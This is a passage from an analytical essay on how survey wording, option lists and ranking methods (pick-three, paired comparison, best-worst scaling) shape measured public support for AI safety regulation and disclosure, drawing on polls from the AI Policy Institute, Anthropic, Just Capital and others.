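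The safety option in the earlier poll also required a government board to approve each model before deployment. Respondents who wanted safety standards without a board could reject the board only by choosing no regulation at all. Dropping the board made no visible difference to the results, but this is therefore weak evidence that voters are happy to have one.

### The alternative on offer

The survey's questions on data centres show how much support for an option can depend on the alternative. The institute first asked people to choose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific regulation. The ban won by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems were subject to guardrails, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the regulated data centre.

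Since the same people answered both questions, at least a third of those who chose the ban the first time did not choose it the second. They had preferred a ban to an unregulated data centre, which is a weaker view than wanting no data centre. The ban also moved from second to first in the list of answers, so if every respondent saw the same order, the move could account for some of the 19-point fall. In its press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), the institute says a data centre with guardrails has majority support. It had a majority against an unregulated one, 73% to 6%, but only a plurality against a ban.

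The change was larger for AI models themselves. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters supported a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's, but 21% did when the alternative was mandatory guardrails. At least two-thirds of the ban's supporters switched to guardrails or became unsure, so a headline that 63% of voters want to halt AI development would badly misrepresent their views.

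The main problem with the 78% figure is also the rival option, which would place no regulatory requirements on AI systems and make users alone responsible for illegal activity. That is less regulation than California already has. A pollster who asked people to choose between published test results and total secrecy would probably get a similarly lopsided answer. A more informative question would compare full publication with a published summary, or with full results that only an independent reviewer could read.

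Polls from other organisations show a similar pattern. The institute found that 55% of voters supported working with other countries on shared AI safety standards and 26% opposed it. Among those who took a side, 68% were in support. In a Fox News (2026) poll in May, voters had to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, and 51% chose coordination while 49% chose independence. Six in ten Republicans in that poll preferred to act independently, whereas more Republicans supported shared standards than opposed them in the institute's survey.

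Adding a third option can also change the results. Voters in the institute's survey preferred government-led to company-led safety standards by 62% to 24%. When Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, 43% said the companies, 28% the government and 26% an independent third party. The two questions also differ in subject, since someone can hold a carmaker responsible for safe brakes and still want the government to write the standard. Still, the 62% does not establish a general preference for putting the government in charge.

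### The effect of arguments against oversight

The institute says its forced choices paired each option with "its strongest objection", but two of the five, questions 13 and 26, include no objection. The other objections are mostly abstract, such as red tape, slower innovation and government control. The report's introduction gives a more concrete objection, that early regulation would sacrifice faster drug discovery and wider access to medical and legal expertise. None of the eight questions mentions either benefit.

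A more thorough method is to have people work through the arguments before they answer. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave respondents background information and arguments for and against each AI policy, in a survey lasting about 20 minutes. Majorities in both parties still supported regulation. Another test is to name a specific drawback. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), registered voters chose rules over speed even if the United States might lose its lead in AI as a result.

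Neither approach measures how much an argument changes opinion, because that requires a comparison group that did not see the argument. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta ran a randomised experiment with 2,142 Americans, testing positive and negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, reduced their support for regulation and increased their support for subsidising AI. Information about a concrete benefit can therefore weaken support for regulation, although environmental rules differ from safety reviews.

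Other changes of wording have had little effect. In an early survey of 2,000 Americans, researchers randomly varied whether a statement about the need for careful management referred to AI, robots or both. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, the choice of term did not change the responses.

Few experiments have yet tested the wording of AI policy questions, and none seems to cover pre-release review or disclosure. Survey length is one obstacle. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) asked about regulation that slows AI development in both a "support" and an "oppose" version, which helps detect people who agree with everything. It did not vary its wordings systematically because the survey would have become too long. The AI Policy Institute could have avoided this problem by showing each wording to a random part of its sample, as its methodology describes.

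### Two sponsors and one bill

The clearest evidence on advocacy polling comes from SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of very large AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. That July, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found that 59% of respondents supported the bill and 20% opposed it. In August, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), a poll of 1,005 likely voters in the state by the firm Bold Decision, found 28% support and 46% opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted the Bold Decision result.

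The institute described the bill's safety tests and the liability it would impose for catastrophic harm, then summarised both sides' arguments. Bold Decision told people that small startups could be fined tens of millions of dollars for not following "orders from state bureaucrats" and that companies might leave California, and it gave no argument for the bill. One question earlier, it had told the same people that AI could bring the state up to 11 million jobs in five years.

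Garrison Lovely pointed out in The American Prospect that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, so few small startups would have had to worry. The Chamber replied that the question drew on the bill's language about penalties. Lovely also reported 77% support in a poll commissioned by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill. Support therefore ranged from 28% to 77% within about four months, a far wider spread than in the institute's eight questions. Developments in the debate may explain some of this 49-point difference, but not all of it, because the results match the sponsors' interests so closely.

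*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, makes the harshest general criticism of such polls. It accuses Blue Rose Research of using leading questions and false choices to find messages that help Democratic candidates, and argues, "They are not measuring public opinion; they are optimizing disinformation." The AI Policy Institute's questions are much more balanced than the ones ITIF describes, and a Democratic strategist quoted by Lovely called the institute's SB 1047 wording "a much fairer question" than the Chamber's. But the question behind the 78% figure does offer a false choice, for the reason given above.

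An organisation's declared position does not prove that its survey is biased. The Institute for Family Studies publicly warned against blocking state AI laws before it ran its own survey, and says it worded every question as neutrally as it could. The institute reports in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that several respondents complained the survey was biased in favour of the AI industry.

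The AI Policy Institute has two main answers to its critics. One is that in 2023 it paid YouGov, an established pollster, to repeat some of its questions, and the results closely matched. Because YouGov used identical wording, the match supports the institute's choice of panel but does not show whether the questions were fair.

The other answer is more persuasive. In September 2024, after criticism of its earlier polls, the institute wrote a new SB 1047 survey with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. Their question mentioned audits, a new state board and possible harm to open-source AI. The institute reported in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* that 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. These results are close to the institute's earlier figures and far from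 Bold Decision's.

The bill's supporters did less well in the later questions of the joint survey. When respondents read fuller arguments from each camp, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they also learned which politicians, newspapers and technologists were on each side, the figures were 48% and 33%. The supporters' lead fell from 37 points earlier in the survey to 15, but the questions also changed, so the drop is not a clean measure of persuasion.

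## Choosing three priorities from a list: the Anthropic survey of 52,000 Americans

In November and December 2025, Anthropic asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over to choose their top three from a list of actions that might keep AI development in humanity's interest. This made respondents choose some safety measures over others, which none of the AI Policy Institute's eight oversight questions did. In the results, published in June 2026, 47% chose holding AI companies legally liable for harm and 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth (Anthropic, 2026). Independent watchdogs "with real power" came next at 29%, followed by slowing AI development for safety at 27%.

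None of these four actions involves publishing anything. Legal liability, the most popular, applies after someone has suffered harm, whereas a pre-release disclosure is meant to help people judge the risk beforehand.

Anthropic has a stake in the survey's results. Its policy framework proposes compulsory independent testing of frontier models, transparency requirements, and government power to block or recall dangerous systems, and the company has circulated a draft federal bill. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as favouring common federal standards for "public disclosure of testing and incident reporting".

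The results don't obviously favor Anthropic, the survey's sponsor. The leading answer would expose it to lawsuits, and only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology. But a sponsor influences a survey like this mainly through the list of options, because respondents can choose only what is on it.

### A very large sample

YouGov recruited the respondents from its online panel and aimed for about 1,000 in most states. This gave small states a far larger share of the sample than of the population, so Anthropic had to weight the answers heavily.

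Anthropic reports a national margin of error of 0.6 points. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of 0.43 points, which implies a design effect of about 2, so the survey is about as precise as a random sample of 27,000 people. Even the 3-point gap between liability and putting safety over growth is larger than its margin of error, which is at most slightly more than 1 point.

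Because the survey used opt-in panels, its respondents may still differ from the people they are meant to represent. Anthropic weighted the answers by state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, but not by party or use of AI. It also defined its population as internet users.

### The rest of the list

The text of Anthropic's results names only four actions and does not mention transparency or disclosure as an option. It also omits the full list and the exact wording of the question. If disclosure was on the list, presumably fewer than 27% of respondents chose it, which would be evidence that it is a low priority. If it was not, respondents could not choose it, and the survey would not show how much of a priority it is.

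The list had at least ten actions if every respondent chose three and no unnamed action got more than 27%. With three choices each, the shares of all the actions add up to 300%. The four named actions account for 147 points, and it would take at least six more to make up the remaining 153. The minimum is lower if many people chose fewer than three or said they did not know.

The length of the list determines what counts as a high score. When people choose three options from a list of *k*, the average share is 300/*k* per cent. With ten options the average is 30%, and the 29% for independent watchdogs would be slightly below it. Anthropic used 17 options for a separate question about people's hopes for AI. With a list that long the average is about 18%, and 29% would be well above it.

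Unlike support ratings, a pick-three question prevents acquiescence from raising every option at once, because someone who approves of everything still has to leave most of the list out. But it doesn't record preferences below third place, so disclosure would have a share of zero if every respondent considered it the fourth most important action.

Because respondents could choose only three priorities, people who left an option out may still support it. About 73% of Anthropic's respondents left slowing AI development out of their top three, but two polls that asked about it alone found majority support. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that 72% support pausing or slowing development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said slowing down would be good and 13% said it would be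 bad.

The Reuters/Ipsos pollsters also asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 73% chose safety. In Anthropic's survey, 44% put safety over growth among their top three priorities. The Reuters/Ipsos poll came later, ending in September 2026 after a summer of AI accidents, so opinion may have shifted. Much of the difference probably comes from the format, since respondents weighed safety against one alternative in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and perhaps nine or more in Anthropic's.

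### Splitting one option into two

The share for each option also depends on how finely the pollster divides the subject. Suppose 40% of people choose "make companies publish safety information" and 29% choose independent watchdogs. The pollster then replaces the publication option with two narrower ones, "publish test results" and "publish accident records".

If the 400 people divide evenly and each still spends one choice on publication, the two new options get 20% each. Both are now behind the watchdogs, although nobody has changed their mind. If 100 of the 400 choose both new options and the rest divide evenly, each gets 25%. In general, when a share *p* chose the original option and a share *b* chooses both replacements, each replacement gets:

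(*p* + *b*)/2

This is lower than *p* unless everyone who chose the original now chooses both. Those who choose both have to drop something else, so other options can also lose support. The calculation assumes that the narrower wording attracts nobody new, which may not be true.

Anthropic's own options overlap in this way. Putting safety over growth and slowing development for safety are similar ideas, and between 44% and 71% of respondents chose at least one of them. If Anthropic had combined the two and kept everyone who chose either, the combined option would have beaten liability's 47% as long as more than about one in nine of the people who chose slowing had not also chosen safety over growth. Liability may therefore have come first because of how Anthropic divided safety into separate options.

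Just Capital, a research organisation that assesses how responsibly companies behave, had a similar problem in August 2026 when it asked 1,000 US adults who should be responsible for monitoring AI safety and allowed one answer. A federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration came first with 23%, while 20% were not sure. Three other answers involved industry: a coalition of AI technology leaders (18%), an international board of industry experts (13%), and an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress (11%). These total 42%, so a pollster who offered a single industry option might have reported that Americans want industry to monitor itself, though some people who chose the association overseen by Congress would presumably have objected to that description.

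### Fears without a limit

Anthropic measured fears differently, asking respondents to flag every harm that concerned them from a list of 20 and rate their worry on a five-point scale. It counted everyone above the lowest point as worried, whether their worry was mild or severe.

Job loss came first at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

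Respondents could choose only three of the 17 hopes, and curing diseases such as cancer led with 48%. Anthropic warns that the figures for hopes and fears "aren't comparable", and the same applies to its list of actions. The figures of 64% for a fear and 48% for a hope therefore don't show that Americans' fears of AI outweigh their hopes. The least common fear, at 27%, scored higher than the hopes tied for third, technological progress and an easier life, at 23% each. The limit on choices is enough to explain this, because the average hope could not score above 18%, while every fear could in principle have reached 100%.

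Even without the limit of three choices, the ranking still depends on which concerns are listed. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports a study in which misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest among 16 concerns. Job loss was not in the top three, although it came first in every state in Anthropic's survey. Clearer Thinking, which published the study, compiled its list from concerns that people had expressed online. It gathered its data in October 2025, only a month before Anthropic began. The two surveys also used different samples and rating methods, so the lists may not explain all of the difference.

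The low ranking of rogue AI makes it unclear what the 44% who chose safety over growth meant by safety. When Anthropic asked about eight areas of AI policy, a majority wanted the government to play more than a minimal role in only two, privacy and child safety. Respondents who had those in mind would find little of interest in a system card's results on virology and cyberattacks.

### Trust in companies, governments and experts

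Anthropic also asked which institutions people trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Forty-three percent trusted independent experts, 20% the federal government, 20% international bodies, 19% state and local government, and 15% AI companies. Verasight's trust question had not included independent experts.

Experts also came first in the spring survey reported in Fathom's *New Poll* (2026), even though that survey was quite different from Anthropic's. The ranking of technology companies depends on the question, since they came second in Fathom's survey, 10 points below experts, but last in Anthropic's, 28 points below.

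Anthropic's survey does not establish that people want outsiders to verify a model's safety more than they want the developer to publish its results, though these figures could suggest it. One reason is that trusting an institution to make decisions is different from wanting it to act. Only 20% of respondents trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, yet 71% wanted it involved in developing and regulating AI. Similarly, people who distrust AI companies may still want them to publish test results. Distrust could even strengthen that wish, since independent experts need evidence to check.

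The heaviest AI users' answers also cast doubt on the idea that people want oversight mainly out of distrust. Anthropic identified 2,717 people who used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than other respondents did, yet 74% favoured government involvement.

Trust may have more effect on who people want as the overseer. In Just Capital's August survey, 29% of daily AI users wanted an industry coalition to monitor safety, compared with 18% of all respondents. Both surveys are consistent with trusting and distrustful people both wanting oversight but disagreeing about who should provide it.

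The watchdog option is also an imperfect measure of demand for verification. A watchdog with "real power" can presumably punish companies or stop a release, which goes well beyond checking test results. Some respondents may have wanted only the checking, and others may have chosen the option mainly because of the power.

Transparency is popular in surveys that do offer it as an option. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans wanted AI research to prioritize the principles of safety, transparency and accountability. When the research firm Public First asked about policies one at a time, majorities of Americans supported both making AI companies legally liable and making them disclose details of their models and training. Gallup found majority support for testing by independent experts.

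Like Verasight's poll, these surveys did not make people choose between publication and verification. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that many people want someone other than the developer to judge whether a model is safe. To test which they value more, a pollster could offer a choice between full test results that no outsider has checked and an outside review whose details stay confidential.

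### Just Capital's ranking of priorities for companies

A pick-three question gives little information about options near the bottom of the list. Just Capital avoided this problem in its survey by using best-worst scaling, which gives every item a score. *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* describes the survey, which 2,012 US adults completed online between March 12 and 16, 2026. Just Capital weighted the answers to match census figures but gives no margin of error, because it did not select the sample at random.

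The three highest priorities for companies were preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data and privacy. Using AI to advance health, education and engineering also ranked highly, above workforce disruption and environmental effects.

Workforce disruption ranked lower than the 64% who feared job loss in Anthropic's survey might suggest. People can worry about losing jobs and still think a company's first duty is to avoid harming or deceiving its customers. They may also doubt that companies will do much to protect jobs.

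Another Just Capital survey shows how much people's priorities depend on what the list is about. In April, Just Capital asked 1,000 adults who used AI or had some interest in it how companies should distribute the profits it generates. *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that 63% put reinvestment in the workforce in their top three, and 57% chose lower prices. Reinvestment in the workforce ranked first, although workforce disruption had ranked below safety and innovation a month earlier.

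Just Capital has used the public's priorities to decide which corporate disclosures to track. It says it developed nine disclosure areas from 14 issues that its polling produced. It then checked what 1,002 large US companies had made public. Only 10% had a policy on preventing harm, deception or manipulation, which Just Capital calls the public's top priority. Policies covered human oversight at 14% of the companies and data protection at 23%. The most common disclosure, made by 26%, was that the company's board oversees AI.

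These disclosures are about corporate policy, and most of the companies use AI rather than develop frontier models. The criteria are lenient, since a company gets credit for harm prevention if its published principles explicitly address it. None of the nine areas covers safety-test results or accident records, so a frontier developer could score nine out of nine without publishing a system card.

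Just Capital asked people what companies should prioritise and inferred from their answers what companies should disclose. Someone whose first priority is preventing deception might want to see tests of whether a model deceives its users, or might prefer fines for companies whose models do. That person might rank a published policy promising to prevent deception much lower.

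## Ranking by paired comparison: which risks the public wants tested

In June 2023, about 1,000 Americans compared statements about AI safety two at a time, and their votes ranked 136 statements. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports the results. It was published by the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to influence AI and wanted to know which risks of language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) people thought companies should measure and reduce.

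Participants voted on ways to complete a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public". The sentence didn't mention testing, and the statements that ranked highest were broad ones about understanding and regulating AI, so the ranking is only an indirect guide to which tests people want.

### How the exercise worked

The group recruited its participants over two weeks to match the US population on gender, age, income and region. It told them that the process would inform decisions at leading AI laboratories, and OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond to them. A promise of influence may make people vote more carefully, but it may also attract people who already care about AI. OpenAI also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. If their votes counted towards the same ranking, the sample was less representative than its demographics suggest.

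Participants voted on All Our Ideas, a website that began at Princeton University. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) explains how it works. The site shows two statements, and the participant picks one or clicks "I can't decide". They can continue through as many pairs as they like. They can also submit their own statements, which later participants see once the organisers approve them. The software favours pairs with few votes, which helps late additions catch up in votes.

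Paired comparison has some advantages over the surveys in earlier sections. People can't approve of everything, as they could in Verasight's poll. They also can't easily promote a favourite, because the software chooses the pairs. And splitting one idea into two statements distorts the results less than in Anthropic's pick-three question, since both statements can still win every comparison except the one between them.

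Participants could also add items missing from the organisers' list. Salganik and Levy describe an older experiment on what people value in a job. When researchers offered five answers, nearly everyone chose one of them, but when people answered in their own words, almost 60% gave an answer outside the five.

However, the organisers kept some control over the list. They wrote 92 of the 136 statements, and participants wrote the other 44. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they could not act on, including a statement that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". Because they removed that preference, the ranking can't show how many people would have put it first.

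### The top and bottom of the ranking

Each statement received a score from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of comparisons it won. The table paraphrases the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring statements.

| "I want to make sure..." | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI systems and do not rely too heavily on something they don't understand | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
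| AI has controls for checking facts, detecting hate speech and planned violence, and refusing harmful questions | 64 |
| AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and those with access to its development are transparent about how it works | 63 |
| People do not get too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners | 37 |
| The model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with | 37 |
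| Governments regulate AI models like nuclear weapons, because they are dangerous | 35 |
| AI systems can speak as freely as people | 33 |
| AI runs wild, without regulations or disclaimers | 20 |

Participants wrote all five top-ranked statements. If all 136 statements had been equally likely to reach the top five, this would have happened only about 0.3% of the time. One explanation is that participants wrote in broader terms than the organisers. Hardly anyone would vote against AI helping people, and the top statement combines public understanding with overreliance, so it could attract votes for either. A narrow statement about one kind of test is less likely to win against statements like these.

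Participants may also have worded their ideas better. In an earlier survey on the same website, the top idea for New York City's environmental plan was to protect drinking water by banning fracking in the watershed. City staff told Salganik and Levy they would have written "protect the watershed". If specialists wrote every item in a ranking of AI disclosures, "report remaining risks after mitigation" might rank lower than a plainer description of the same thing would.

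One of the lowest-scoring statements seems to contain a mistake. The organisers presumably meant that a model should *not* just repeat what its user will agree with. If participants saw the printed version, its low score means they disliked flattering chatbots, though a reader might think they didn't care about the flattery.

The Collective Intelligence Project sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores in each. Oversight, understanding and governance scored highest, and misuse ranked highest among the specific kinds of risk. Complaints about heavy-handed regulation scored lowest by far. The group concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any particular risk.

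That conclusion calls for caution. The top two categories contained five statements each and the bottom one contained three, and small groups produce extreme averages more easily. The governance category, with 32 statements, is better evidence. The wording of the question also favored statements supporting oversight, because a sentence that begins with making AI safe leads much more naturally to oversight than to removing the rules.

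A ranking shows only that people preferred some statements to others, so it can't support the group's claim that participants "categorically reject" an unregulated approach. Letting AI run wild came last, but regulating it like nuclear weapons came third from last, and many people who voted against that statement may have supported milder regulation.

The published results contain little about disclosure. The organisers' topics included whether the public should see the results of risk assessments, but none of the top or bottom five statements is specifically about this, though the fifth-placed statement mentions transparency alongside subversive uses. Statements about assessing AI after its release came 22nd and 33rd, both in the top quarter.

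### From votes to scores

Researchers often turn votes on pairs into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item *i* a score aᵢ. The chance that item *i* beats item *j* is:

exp(aᵢ) / (exp(aᵢ) + exp(aⱼ))

Here exp(a) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an item that scores one unit higher than its rival has a 73% chance. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* explains that such models can also rank chess players, because they allow for weaker players sometimes beating stronger ones.

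Suppose people compare three AI risks and vote as follows. These counts are invented.

| Pair | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks or scams | 300 | 100 |
| Scams or bias | 60 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks or bias | 18 | 4 |

Only differences between scores matter, so we can set the score for bias to 0, which makes exp(a) equal to 1. Scams beat bias by 60 to 40, so exp(a) for scams is 60/40, or 1.5, and the score is 0.41. Cyberattacks beat scams by three to one, so exp(a) for cyberattacks is 3 × 1.5, or 4.5, and the score is 1.50.

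With these scores, cyberattacks should beat bias 4.5/(4.5 + 1), or 82%, of the time. This matches the remaining pair's result, in which cyberattacks won 18 of 22 votes. Real votes are rarely this consistent, so ranking software such as Scorio looks for the scores that make all the recorded votes most probable.

All Our Ideas shows its users a simpler score, based on an item's wins (*w*) and losses (*l*) across all its pairs:

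100 × (w + 1) / (w + l + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 give a new statement a score of 50 and stop it from jumping to 0 or 100 after a single vote. The next table compares this score with the Bradley–Terry results for the three risks.

| Risk | Bradley–Terry score | Average chance of beating the other two | All Our Ideas score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 1.50 | 78% | 75 |
| Scams | 0.41 | 43% | 32 |
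| Bias | 0 | 29% | 36 |

The simpler score puts bias above scams, although scams won when people compared the two directly. This happens because 400 of the 500 comparisons involving scams were against cyberattacks, the strongest item, and the website's formula doesn't adjust for the strength of an item's rivals. I chose lopsided numbers to make the problem visible. In practice the website spreads votes more evenly across pairs, and in two real surveys Salganik and Levy found a correlation of about 0.95 between its scores and those from a fuller statistical model.

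### Representative people and unrepresentative votes

The website's formula also gives every vote equal weight, so someone who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once. In the two surveys that Salganik and Levy studied, a small number of people voted far more than the rest. Counting exactly ten votes per person to give people equal influence, and excluding everyone who cast fewer, would have discarded about 75% of the votes. The 1,000 participants in 2023 may have matched the population, but their votes would represent it only if people who voted often and people who voted rarely had similar views.

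Chance error depends on how many votes each statement received, and the Collective Intelligence Project doesn't give a total in its account of its method. New Yorkers cast about 22 votes each in their city's survey. At that rate, 1,000 people would cast 22,000 votes, and each of the 136 statements would appear in about 320 comparisons. A score near 50 would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and probably more, because votes by the same person are not independent.

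By that estimate, the top five statements are too close to put in order, though all of them are clearly ahead of the bottom five. The results for two nearly identical statements suggest that the exact ranks are unreliable. The concern that people might use AI to spread misinformation came 8th, while the concern that they might use it for disinformation came 35th. Only disinformation has to be deliberate, but that distinction probably doesn't explain a gap of 27 places.

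### Best-worst scaling

Paired comparison needs a lot of votes, since 136 statements make 9,180 possible pairs. Best-worst scaling gets more information from each answer, because people pick both the most and the least important item on a short list. Just Capital used this method to rank corporate priorities.

A survey question might list four disclosures about a new model: the results of dangerous-capability tests, the identity of the testers, the developer's incident history, and the risks that remain after safeguards. If a respondent picks incident history as most important and the testers' identity as least important, her two choices settle five of the six possible pairs. She ranks incident history above the other three disclosures, and she ranks test results and remaining risks above the testers' identity. Only the order of test results and remaining risks is unknown.

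The simplest way to score the answers is to subtract the share of people who chose an item as least important from the share who chose it as most important. With 200 invented respondents, the results might be:

| Disclosure | Most important | Least important | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining risks | 70 | 30 | +20% |
| Incident history | 60 | 40 | +10% |
| Dangerous-capability results | 50 | 50 | 0% |
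| Identity of the testers | 20 | 80 | −30% |

Respondents were divided on dangerous-capability results, which scored zero because a quarter put them first and another quarter put them last. An item that nobody put first or last would also score zero, so researchers should report both percentages as well as the score.

For a longer list, researchers show each person several short lists with different combinations of items. For example, nine lists of four are enough to show each of twelve disclosures three times.

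Medical researchers use this method to find out which features of a treatment matter most. *Identification of Relevant Attributes for Liver Cancer Therapies (IRALCT)* reports that respondents chose certainty of removing the whole tumour as most important 81% of the time and as least important 2% of the time. Patients and physicians disagreed only about the order of the three least important items. People without medical training ordered the items differently, but the same four items ranked highest in every group. The public and specialists might also agree on which AI disclosures matter most and differ on how they rank the rest.

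A ranking is of little use if people would give a different one a few months later. Vo, Woode and Chen tested this in *Test-Retest Reliability of Case 1 Best-Worst Scaling* by having members of the Australian public judge 20 features of AI in health care twice, six months apart. The most and least important features were similar both times. The most important were that AI does no harm, is accurate, and protects privacy and data. The least important included promoting innovation, letting industry regulate itself, and knowing who funded an AI system.

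The researchers describe the method's reliability as good, based on a statistic that measures how closely two sets of results agree. However, they analysed only the 316 people who said their attitudes towards AI had not changed, which would tend to make the rankings look more stable. They also seem to have compared group averages, which can stay the same while individuals change their minds in opposite directions. Still, the study suggests that a best-worst ranking of AI disclosures could capture more than a passing mood, at least at the top and bottom of the list.

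### Public concerns since 2023

The 2023 ranking is now mainly of historical interest. Participants were judging chatbots that mostly answered questions in text, and the Collective Intelligence Project doesn't seem to have repeated the exercise. It has since turned to international surveys called Global Dialogues. Its *How the World Lives with AI* draws on seven rounds of these surveys, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, and covers how people use AI, how much they trust it and what they expect from it.

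Some of these surveys cover behaviour that the 2023 participants had little reason to consider. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports the sixth round's answers from more than a thousand people about AI agents, which can make bookings or move money for a user. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes situations, even if this makes them slower.

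Another of the group's projects is closer to the original aim of letting the public decide what to test. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025), about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging whether an AI system is politically biased. The group reports more than 70% agreement across political camps on what counts as bias. The participants helped decide how to test for political bias, but not whether it deserved testing more than other risks.

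In 2023, respondents ranked misuse by people above the risks of advanced AI, such as systems taking over, and that order seems to have lasted. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a survey of 2,051 US adults in which most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the same order that month, although 73% of its respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

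Verasight's June 2026 poll asked whether people were very, somewhat or not at all concerned about each of six specific risks. The table gives the percentage who were very concerned about each.

| Risk | All adults | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | 51% | 42% | 61% |
| Help with developing biological or chemical weapons | 48% | 34% | 59% |
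| Job loss | 47% | 44% | 47% |
| AI that humans can no longer control or shut down | 46% | 34% | 56% |
| AI speeding up the development of more powerful AI | 43% | 29% | 53% |
| The United States falling behind China | 25% | 16% | 29% |

Cyberattacks probably worry more people than loss of control. If a quarter of respondents were very concerned about only one of the two, the margin of error on the 5-point gap would be about 3 points. Weapons, job loss and loss of control are too close to rank.

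The order also depends on age. Job loss is level with cyberattacks among adults under 30, but well behind the other three leading risks among those aged 65 and over. Older respondents were more worried about nearly everything else on the list, so part of the difference may come from how readily each group chooses "very" as an answer.

These ratings are easier to compare with Anthropic's survey of fears, in which job loss came first and rogue AI last, than with the 2023 ranking. Respondents could say they were very concerned about all six risks, and at least 85% were somewhat or very concerned about each of the first five. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports similarly close results from a poll on what the government should do. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human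 control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

Asking how worried people are also leaves it unclear whether they think a harm is likely, severe or both. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports how 272 experts separately rated the probability and severity of 24 risks, and who they thought was responsible for dealing with them. Surveys of the public could also separate probability from severity. Someone who thinks a cyberattack is likely may want to know how often a model succeeds at one, while someone who thinks it unlikely but disastrous may care more about the safeguards.

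### Worry and the wish to see test results

Verasight asked people how concerned they are about each risk, so its list doesn't show which test results they want to see. Developers do test for some of these risks, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers both biology and cyberattacks. But suppose four people all tell Verasight they are very concerned that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. One wants the developer to publish its test results. Another wants the results to go only to the government, because the details might help an attacker. The third wants the model kept off the market whatever the results, and the fourth would rather not think about it.

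Developers also can't test for some of these worries before release. A company can measure whether a model can do an accountant's tasks, but whether accountants lose their jobs depends on employers, prices and the law. For people who fear losing work, wage insurance may be more useful than a longer system card.

Some evidence suggests that strong worry doesn't lead people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about human extinction have not produced sustained public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and partly because the threat seems unconnected to their own lives. Reading about safety tests takes less effort than campaigning, but people could avoid it for the same reasons.

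The Australian ranking offers a more direct comparison because it included outcomes and information on the same list. Respondents ranked avoiding harm among the most important features and knowing who funded an AI system among the least important. Funding is only one kind of information, and patients may care more about a hospital AI system's error rate. But the ranking shows that people can care a great deal about safety and very little about a particular disclosure.

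When the Collective Intelligence Project invited six of its participants to a discussion with OpenAI, they asked for plainer explanations of how chatbots work. One was surprised to learn that he could not teach a chatbot new traits just by talking to it. The group also recommended that companies explain evaluation and audit results in plain language. But the six had volunteered for the discussion, and much of what they wanted to know would help them use a chatbot rather than judge whether a company should release it.

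A survey could connect worry with disclosure by naming one risk and asking people to rank possible responses to it, such as publishing the test results, having an independent expert check them, or delaying the model's release. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to ask people to choose between whole approaches to governing AI, though not between disclosures.

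## Trade-offs between policies: a conjoint experiment in seven countries

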